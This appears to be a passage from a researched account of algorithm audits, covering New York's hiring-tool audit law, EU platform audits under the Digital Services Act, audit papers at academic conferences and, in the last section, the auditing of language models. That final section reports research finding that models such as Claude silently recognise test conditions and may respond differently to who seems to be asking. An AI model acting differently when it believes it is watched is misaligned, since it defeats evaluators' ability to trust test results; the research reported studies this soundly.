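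For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked under the law, most of them providers of audits or related services. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that software makers and large employers had lobbied for this narrow definition. The duty also falls on employers rather than software makers, mainly because few of the makers are based in New York. An employer therefore has to arrange an audit of software that it rents and usually can't inspect.

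The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the product. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a contracted audit, although many people who write about the law call it third-party. People in the trade disagreed about what independence required. Some early audits came from another department of the same company, on the theory that a separate department was independent enough. Some auditors advised clients on how to improve their results, while others thought that an auditor should give no advice. American law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit, as two interviewees pointed out, but Local Law 144 has no such rule.

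### What the audit calculates

The auditor works out each group's selection rate if the tool picks applicants, or the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample if the tool gives scores. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, such as Black women. The pymetrics audit had left out these combinations. The employer has to post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

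The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can post the figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The other rows of the table keep the same 200 applicants but change the circumstances.

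| Version of the example | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published calculation | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Another 20 applicants did not state their sex; all were women and none advanced | 50 of 100 | 40 of 120 | 0.67 |
| The same 20 were women and all advanced | 50 of 100 | 60 of 120 | 1.00 |
| The auditor adds data from another employer, which advanced half of its 900 men and half of its 900 women | 500 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 | 0.98 |

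The second and third rows show the effect of missing data. The auditor must leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown and report how many there were. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x).

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. In 70 per cent of cases the impact ratio could have been below 0.8, on the worst-case assumption that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as known ones. In 83 per cent of these audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones.

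The last row matters because the law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post a reassuring figure that mostly reflects other employers' hiring. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were reading.

For tools that give scores, the audit can also miss disparities in hiring, because it compares the share of each group scoring above the median, while an employer may use a higher cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio is 0.33.

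An employer with too little data of its own may use test data instead, and 16 per cent of the reports were based on test data. In some of these, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit met a formal requirement without providing any information about the tool.

Even a complete and honest calculation doesn't show why results differ between groups. The invented applicants in the résumé experiments differed only in name, but real applicants also differ in qualifications. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove discrimination, which can occur even when the ratio is high. The audit also omits age and disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

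Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude particular periods from the data if the report discloses it. Auditors have also not agreed on how to calculate impact ratios. The law defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest rate, so it cannot exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained one that did.

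### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the hiring-tool audits required in New York, as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were assigned 391 employers and had up to 30 minutes for each. After the researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit.

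The study can't show how many of the other 95 per cent were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may never have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the result private, or posted it somewhere that a student would not find in half an hour. Some of these employers have broken the law and others have done nothing wrong, but an outsider can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

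Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The sample over-represents employers that hire Cornell graduates, so firms that fill warehouse or restaurant jobs may behave differently.

An employer that the law covers can still save money by not publishing its audit. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation. An employer that posts a low impact ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants' lawyers, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the penalty. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8, though people in the audit business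 said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Selective publication is the most likely explanation for the difference, but it can't be confirmed from the published reports.

By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. In this collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, compared with nine of the 386 individual ratios in the earlier reports. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3 per cent of ratios are low and fall at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race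 and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women.

The law requires a new audit every year, but the team found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier report.

### The auditors' difficulties

The calculation is easy, and the audit firm Eticas has built software to do it, which its staff Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Getting the data is harder because the legal duty falls on the employer, while the maker of the software often holds the records and has no duty to hand them over. Some interviewees told Groves and colleagues that confidentiality agreements between the two had blocked their access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with the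 maker.

Clients also lacked data on race and sex, and some believed that a company that didn't record this data could not be biased. The city's rules forbid auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that guessing from names still happened. One client had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is evenly split.

The rules give little guidance on how to choose the data. One auditor remarked that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Impact ratios could therefore rise without any change in hiring, so a rise would not by itself show that the law is working.

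The interviewees saw some benefits. Audits gave them an opening to discuss data handling and bias with companies that had never considered either, and some clients wrote down for the first time how their system worked. The follow-on consulting also paid better than the audit. One interviewee called the law "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. The interviewees had services to sell, but even so, most of them thought the law did not work well as a way of auditing.

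### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that few employers break the law.

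The department had also looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from collections made by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 companies had therefore published something, so neither the department nor the comptroller learned from these reviews about employers that should have posted an audit and hadn't.

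Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and read audits more closely. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and, citing limited resources, would not commit to looking for them without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.

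The department's position may have changed since. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

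### How a platform audit works in the EU

Audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act are much broader than those under Local Law 144. The auditor has to judge whether the platform has met all of its duties under the relevant chapter of the act. Some of these duties are simple, such as publishing a contact address, but others are open-ended, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, children or public health. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to data and premises and answer its questions.

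The act has stricter rules on independence than New York's. An audit firm may not sell the platform other services connected with the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. Critics still worry about "audit capture", in which a firm goes easy on a platform because it wants to be hired again.

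In October 2023 the Commission set out the method in a delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules adopted under powers in the act. The method borrows heavily from accounting. Auditors must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, the level required in a full audit of a company's accounts.

To decide how much work that takes, the auditor considers three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a breach arises in the first place, given what the platform does. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Accountants often treat the overall risk as the product of the three:

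audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

If a breach has a 50 per cent chance of arising, the platform's checks miss 40 per cent of breaches and the auditor misses 25 per cent of those, the chance of wrongly clearing the platform is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 per cent. If the platform's checks missed 80 per cent, the auditor would have to test more thoroughly and miss only 12.5 per cent to keep the risk at 5 per cent. For a duty such as reducing risks to public debate, nobody has the data to estimate these percentages, so auditors can use the model only to guide their judgement.

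For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion shows little about how much is wrong. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion on a duty, which auditors call a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor has to explain why in the report.

Unless the opinion is simply positive, the auditor also recommends changes. The platform must reply within a month in an "audit implementation report". It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any other steps it has taken, although *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) presents it as bound to take the measures needed to carry the recommendations out. The platform must publish the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit, but it may black out confidential passages.

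### The first reports on social media platforms

Large accounting firms did much of the European platform auditing, though they had stayed out of the New York market, at least during its first months. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists, among others, EY's reports on Facebook, YouTube, Google Search, Snapchat and Pinterest. KPMG audited TikTok.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. It examined how the auditors had checked three duties that depend on algorithms.

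| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not confirm that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported checking that YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
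| Use no sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target advertisements | Noted that advertisers can't select such categories | Noted that advertisers are responsible by contract for the data they use | Tested that the system blocks forbidden keywords |

The auditors tested the same duties in very different ways. The YouTube auditors at least checked whether the options changed anything, although they didn't measure how much. The Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical, even though people use the two platforms differently. The checks in the third row all concern the platform's rules and settings. None would reveal whether a system had learned to pick out people with an illness from the videos they watch, without an advertiser naming the illness.

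TikTok received worse audit results than the other platforms, possibly because its auditors were more candid. On recommendations, KPMG wrote that "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" that TikTok had made to its systems. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones for claims that were just as hard to verify. Counting negative conclusions is a poor way to rank platforms, because an auditor that tests harder and reports its doubts can make its client look worse than a platform whose auditor did less.

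KPMG's disclaimer on protecting minors had a different cause, the Commission's existing investigation into TikTok on that subject. KPMG gave no opinion while the investigation continued. This avoids a clash between a hired firm and the regulator, but it also means that auditors tell the public least about the duties on which the regulator has the most serious doubts.

A second round of reports followed in late 2025. Repeating the audits could help, because auditors can check whether a platform did what it promised the year before.

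### What the Commission and a Dutch court found

The Commission can investigate platforms without relying on the auditors. It can demand documents, question staff and fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. It found that selling blue check marks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that the platform's archive of advertisements was hard to use and incomplete, and that X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. An outsider could check much of this by using the service, without seeing its internal controls.

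In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, and that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult for users to report illegal content. Companies can reply to such findings before there is a final decision. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and that the company had not properly assessed the harm to minors and others. That finding came two years after the investigation began, and for at least part of that time TikTok's auditor had given no opinion on the closely related duty to protect minors.

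EY had reported that Facebook's and Instagram's options for changing recommendations were "directly and easily accessible". In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam found that they were not, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. Users had to look for the feed without profiling, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when reopened. The court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to keep the user's choice. The ruling was interim, Meta said it would appeal, and the apps may have changed after the audit period ended in June 2024. But if the apps already switched back during that period, an auditor would have seen it by selecting the option, closing the app and opening it again.

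### Data access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the act also lets outside researchers, including those at non-profits, ask very large platforms for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. The findings against X, Meta and TikTok concerned this right.

Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that platforms do not make public. Researchers studying recommendations, for example, might need data on which videos the system showed to different age groups and how it ranked them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or platforms' measures against them, and they must publish the results free of charge.

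A national regulator, not the platform, decides who qualifies. For most of the largest platforms this is the Irish media regulator, because the companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. If the regulator approves a request, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the order, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

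The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide on an application. Someone who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for an answer, before negotiating the transfer and starting the analysis, so this route has had little time to produce finished audits. It does fix two weaknesses of the 2020 election experiments, in which Meta chose the academics and had a large say in what they could ask. Meta decides neither under Article 40, but it still compiles the data, and outsiders have few ways to check that a dataset is complete.

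### Do these audits only check paperwork?

The main complaint about the EU's audits is that they confirm that policies and controls exist but don't measure how platforms affect their users. The first-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of subjects other than financial accounts. Under it, auditors gather evidence by inspecting documents and settings, watching staff carry out procedures, asking questions, seeking confirmation from outsiders and repeating procedures themselves. Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit systems that stay the same until someone changes them. A payroll control that works in March will probably work in April, but a recommendation system keeps learning from new data, and its owner constantly runs experiments on it.

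Vague duties make the problem worse. The act requires platforms to explain the "most significant" criteria behind their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language", but defines neither phrase, so each platform and auditor has to invent a benchmark. Meta's auditors, for instance, took "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor to mean the age the user had typed in, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would not count as a minor in the audit.

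The evidence can also be circular, because much of it comes from the platform being audited. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to certain accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok displays explanations would have found nothing wrong.

They propose adding sock puppet audits as a remedy. To check the ban on profiling minors for advertising, an auditor could register one group of fake accounts as 15-year-olds who watch football and another as 15-year-olds who watch make-up videos. If the advertisements differ more between the groups than between identical accounts within a group, the platform is probably using what the accounts watched to choose the advertisements. As usual with this method, the fake accounts may not behave like real teenagers,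 but the audit tests for the outcome the law is meant to prevent.

The auditors have a reasonable defence. A few hundred fake accounts can test one feature in one country for a few weeks, whereas an Article 37 audit has to cover dozens of duties over a year. Many of those duties concern procedures, such as handling complaints, and inspecting records is the right way to check them. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors may have tested more than outsiders can see, because the published reports leave out confidential annexes with technical details. They also accept that fixed benchmarks could become too rigid for platforms that differ widely and change quickly. A platform that has to document its controls also creates records that the Commission can later demand.

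These arguments justify inspecting documents, but not making claims about accuracy without giving a figure. An auditor can choose a measure that suits the platform and still publish it, along with the sample and the result.

A common standard would not be enough by itself. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied five audits of software that American crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. The profession has had a written standard for such audits since 2020, and all five could count as meeting it. The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to identify the kinds of sample on which the software fails and stop using it for them, but none of the audits set such limits. The standard required laboratories to "consider" or "address" various matters, which they could do with little or no testing. Judges may still treat compliance as a sign that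 the software is reliable.

### A number in New York and an opinion in Europe

Local Law 144 requires a narrow test, a ratio of selection rates that anyone with those rates can recalculate. Gerchick and colleagues did so and found audits with inconsistent figures. The Digital Services Act requires a broader review, in which an audit firm gives its opinion. The review can cover matters that a ratio can't measure, such as whether a platform took a risk to elections seriously, but readers have to trust the firm's judgment.

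| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Very large platforms |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer | The platform |
| Question | How do selection or scoring rates differ by race and sex? | Has the platform met its duties under the act? |
| Published result | Rates and impact ratios | An opinion, with a conclusion on each duty |
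| After a bad result | No further duty under this law | The platform must act on the recommendations or explain why not |
| Greatest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The formula in a misleading New York audit is usually sound, but the data are poor because the auditor pooled several employers' records or had no information on most applicants. In a weak European audit, by contrast, the auditor may have had plenty of data but no agreed measure to apply to it.

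Outsiders can spot a missing audit far more easily in Europe than in New York, because the Commission publishes a list of the platforms it has designated, all of which must be audited. New York has no list of employers that use hiring tools, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on one public page. That would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching, but it would not reveal employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt. To find them, a city would have to require every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or its reason for not needing one.

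## Audits at academic conferences, 2018–2026

Academic auditors rely on peer review for the authority that legally required audits get from the law. In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal publishes it. Conferences do much of the reviewing in computer science, and they sort submissions into subject areas so that each paper reaches reviewers who know the field. Since 2018, some conferences have included audits in these subject areas, but always together with other kinds of research.

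### From "algorithm audits" to "evaluations"

The conference now called FAccT, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, first met in New York in February 2018. Latanya Sweeney, who had studied the arrest advertisements, gave a keynote, according to the proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). That year FAccT asked authors to choose from six topics, one of which was "Measurement and Algorithm Audits", and FAccT kept it as one of eight tracks in 2019. In 2020 the organisers divided papers by discipline instead, with separate calls for computer science, law and other fields, as FAT*'s *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* explains. (FAT* was the conference's earlier abbreviation.)

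By 2024, an area at FAccT again had audits in its title. "Audits and evaluation practices", the first of six areas, covered "audits and evaluations of data, algorithms, models, systems and applications" as well as papers about metrics. FAccT (2024) renamed the area "Evaluations and evaluation practices" for the following year. The description still included audits and now also mentioned safety and privacy, in line with the chairs' aim of making the conference a "big tent". FAccT's 2026 call uses the same name and separately lists audits among its topics of interest.

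FAccT (2025) received 812 full papers, 12 per cent more than the year before, and accepted 218. More than half of the submissions used the evaluation area, and the chairs said that this made the label "somewhat uninformative" for its purpose of helping to match papers with reviewers. The area also covers metrics and methods of evaluation, and authors could choose several areas, so the figure doesn't show how many submissions were audits. For 2026, the conference promised to match reviewers' disciplines more closely to the areas authors choose, after misunderstandings over highly interdisciplinary papers. It also added a stage at which authors can revise a paper and reviewers read it again.

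In 2024, FAccT told researchers who experiment on working websites, including those running sock puppet audits, to obey the law, avoid deception unless it is essential and disclose the audit afterwards. The requirement to obey the law is awkward for auditors in the United States, where the law on false accounts remains unsettled.

### Audits of datasets and evaluations at NeurIPS

The AI conference NeurIPS opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 and renamed it Evaluations and Datasets in 2026. The track's chairs argued that researchers often disagree because they have tested systems in different ways, so the testing itself deserves study. As at FAccT, audits are part of a wider category, which here is evaluation and also includes benchmarks, user studies and red-teaming. The track invites audits of existing datasets and of earlier evaluations.

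At NeurIPS, authors choose from eight types of paper, two of which mention auditing. The reviewing guidelines describe what to look for in each type.

| What reviewers consider | Audit of a dataset | Audit of an earlier evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Is the method rigorous, and how much does it cover? | Is the analysis systematic, and are negative results carefully controlled? |
| Clarity | Could a reader apply the method to another dataset? | Is there enough detail to judge the claims, even without the code? |
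| Significance | Does it reveal important faults or improve standards? | Does it show how far existing evaluations can be trusted? |
| Originality | Does it offer new standards or protocols? | Does it offer new insights or expose failures? |
| Code | Expected if the audit is automated | Encouraged, and authors who leave it out must justify this |

Northcutt's study of wrong labels in test data could fit either column, but an audit of a hiring tool or a social media feed fits neither well. None of the eight types is specifically for audits of products, though such an audit could still enter the track, for example as an empirical analysis.

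### Other places where auditors publish

Birhane and colleagues counted 341 papers from 2018 to 2022 that conducted or discussed audits. FAccT published 55 of them, and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, published 40. Another 137 came from a group of four conferences that included The Web Conference. The researchers also searched CSCW, a conference on how people collaborate through computers. They chose these venues because audits were likely to appear there, but noted that none focuses mainly on audits. Their review appeared at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

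Many audits are not labelled as audits, so counting only papers with that label probably underestimates the size of the field. When the team searched other proceedings of the ACM, the computing society that runs FAccT, it found only 39 titles containing the word "audit". When it also searched for words such as "bias" and "fairness", it found 103 papers that met its definition.

### Which systems, countries and languages auditors study

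*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms that affect the public. Of these, 29 examined distortion, such as search results that favour one political side, 21 examined discrimination, seven examined plain errors, and five examined the misuse of personal data or other people's content. Bandy found the boundaries between these categories hard to draw. When a second person sorted 12 of the papers, that person and Bandy agreed only moderately, so they revised the definitions and then agreed completely on another 12. Nearly half of the audits, 30, concerned Google.

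The review also listed what a successful audit needs: a system that affects the public, a specific suspected fault, a measure of that fault and a convincing baseline for comparison. The baseline and the measure matter because an auditor who tries enough measures can almost always find one that suggests discrimination, and a company can find one that suggests fairness in the same way.

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) updated this work with 176 studies of online platforms published by the end of 2024. WEIRD is an acronym from psychology for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Auditors published fewer than five such studies a year before 2017, but more than 30 in each of 2023 and 2024.

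| | Studies, out of 176 |
|---|---|
| Included data from the United States | 100 |
| Included data from Germany, the next most studied country | 24 |
| Had an author based in the United States | 96 |
| Examined content in English | 132 |
| Examined content in Mandarin Chinese | 5 |
| Examined content in Hindi | 0 |
| Included Google Search | 67 |
| Included YouTube | 31 |
| Included TikTok | 5 |

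Some of these figures are minimums, because 44 studies covered a mixture of countries that the reviewers did not count separately. The reviewers searched for papers in English, which could exaggerate the skew, but trial searches in six other languages found no other audits that had collected data. Lack of access also explains the skew poorly, since researchers anywhere can use most of these platforms. Where the researchers live explains only part of the skew. For example, researchers based in Switzerland contributed to 15 studies, but none of the studies focused on Switzerland.

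The skew matters even if a platform runs the same software everywhere, because the software selects from different material in each language. A regulator in India can learn very little from a finding that a feed favours one party in the United States. Language can also matter within one country, as shown by the chatbots' failures to answer American voting questions in Spanish.

Auditors have also described people in narrow terms. Of the 38 studies that considered gender, 32 used only two categories. Seventeen studies considered race, and 11 of those covered only the United States. Urman and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed many audits of generative AI, because researchers in that field often call them something else.

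### Which audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues compared academic audits with those by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments, and judged that journalists' audits had the most effect. They cite, for example, reporting that led to the end of a formula for allocating donated livers, which had favoured rich patients in cities. Auditors who brought about change tended to name a particular system, say what its owner should do and take the result to people who could apply pressure. These choices seemed to matter more than whether the auditor had a contract with the company or whether the audit came before or after launch.

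Academics, by contrast, usually focused on measuring faults and seldom demanded a particular remedy. About a third of the abstracts of academic product audits mentioned bias, while only 14 per cent mentioned accountability. An abstract is a crude guide to a paper's aims, but the difference fits what the researchers found when they read the papers.

The comparison between academia and journalism is weaker than it looks. The team collected hundreds of academic papers, many of them little known, but examined just two news outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, which are among the best known. Audits attempted by all newspapers would probably look less impressive as a group, and academic work can take years to have an effect. The advice to name a target and a remedy is still plausible, and the re-audit of face-classification services gives it some support.

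### Audits of whole systems

An AI model can pass an audit and still fail once someone builds it into a product. A hospital's software might, for example, garble patients' records before they reach a diagnostic model. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits that examine connections between the parts of one system, between a system and its users, or between several systems. They found 58 among 4,259 documents. Aircraft makers have long had to audit such connections.

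Of the 58 papers, 65.5 per cent proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Some papers presented as system audits measured only the model. One audit of software for detecting skin cancer reported the model's accuracy but not how it performed in a clinic.

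The review's search ended in November 2024, so it doesn't cover later audits. The growing number of papers about auditing is a poor measure of how many AI products anyone has checked, partly because some of those papers only propose a method. Bandy excluded such papers, and Urman's team counted only studies that tested a platform.

### New methods and repeated checks

Platforms change constantly, so the public often needs old tests repeated. Bandy called for more replication for this reason. Solarova and colleagues add that audits lasting weeks or months could show whether a platform obeys a rule all the time or only for a while. But such audits are laborious, because each platform needs its own automated accounts and each new question requires changes to them. Researchers who need publications also have to consider whether reviewers will value this work.

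The written rules at FAccT and NeurIPS leave room for audits that repeat earlier work. FAccT's 2024 criteria included relevance, quality and potential impact, but not novelty. NeurIPS invites replication studies and says that originality doesn't require a new method or a better score than earlier work. For dataset audits, however, it asks for new protocols that go beyond existing ones, so someone who ran an old test on a new version of a dataset would meet the general rule more easily than the specific one.

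Published examples suggest that repeat audits do best when they also address a new question. Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 re-audit at AIES tested whether public naming had worked, and Metaxa's audit of image search tested how people responded to the pictures. A recheck that found no change would have less to offer by this standard, even if a regulator or customer badly wanted the answer. Davis's team found a high share of proposals, which also suggests that researchers gain more from designing methods than from using them. But none of these reviews covers the papers that conferences rejected, so they can't show whether reviewers or authors are responsible for this pattern.

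Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge 2023 Finalists* describes tools from universities, companies and non-profit groups that reached the final of a competition. Neal Lathia of Monzo Bank made a bot that tests Google's sentiment analysis service once a week on the same public data and posts the results as a timeline. Another finalist, IndieLabel, lets people without technical training audit software that detects abusive comments. The user rates some comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate the rest and shows where the software's ratings would differ. In trials, users found known faults as well as some that had received little attention, such as the software flagging slurs that the insulted groups had reclaimed.

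Universities can also supply the labour for repetitive checks, as Cornell's students did in the search for New York's hiring audits.

### What reviewers can verify

A reviewer can check an auditor's reasoning and, if the data are available, repeat the calculations, but checking how the auditor collected the data is much harder. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that an attempt to reproduce earlier audits of the platform had little success. Some auditors had not published enough detail about their methods. If they also had not saved the videos TikTok recommended, nobody could redo the original calculations or tell whether the recommendation system had changed or only the supply of videos. Auditors can prevent these problems by publishing their code and data, but they can do less about changes to the platform itself, which may be the larger obstacle.

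NeurIPS requires authors to submit code if their main contribution is a reusable tool. Other authors may leave it out if they explain why and describe the work in enough detail. Reviewers at NeurIPS don't have to read supplementary material, and FAccT had the same rule in 2024, so a long appendix on how fake accounts behaved may go unread. Even when data are public, mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, as one did in ProPublica's COMPAS files.

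Products can also change while a paper is under review, so findings that were correct for the version tested can be out of date by the time they are presented. Papers for FAccT's June 2026 conference were due on 13 January, about five months earlier. IBM took less than half that time to replace the product that *Gender Shades* criticised.

Anonymous review poses a particular problem for audits because it can hide the auditor's ties to the auditee. To prevent favouritism, FAccT requires authors to remove their names, acknowledgements and statements of competing interests before submission. Reviewers may therefore be unable to tell whether the auditee paid for the work or employed some of the authors, as pymetrics did in the study of its hiring software. They can judge the method, but only readers of the published paper can assess the auditor's independence, and only if the authors disclose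 their ties.

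## Auditing language models and how much access an auditor needs, 2023–2026

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to audit than COMPAS, whose risk scores auditors could check against later arrests. A language model writes text on almost any subject, and somebody has to judge each answer. One company may use the model to draft emails and another to screen job applicants, so no set of tests covers more than a small part of what it does. Developers also release new versions every few months, which leaves human auditors little time to examine each one. And a model may behave differently if something in the conversation suggests that it is being tested.

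These difficulties have intensified a dispute about access. Many auditors want to look inside the models, while companies want to protect trade secrets, private data and the models' security. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much inside access helps by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

### Models that react to the tester

Test questions often look different from real requests, and a model can detect the difference without mentioning it. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, a second copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions suggested that the model suspected it was being tested on 26 per cent of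 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, but in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

The full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 sets of tests on Claude Opus 4.6. In ten sets, the tool's descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5 per cent of responses, and in seven of those the model never said in its own words that it was being tested. The percentages are rough because the team sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if the description of any one point mentioned a test. The tool also sometimes invents details. But when the researchers rewrote the questions to sound more like real requests, the percentage fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets they tried, which suggests that the tool was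 detecting something real.

A model may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study from the non-profit lab Transluce. They gave Claude the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 users, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user. In one, the model graded someone else's answer, and in another it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem.

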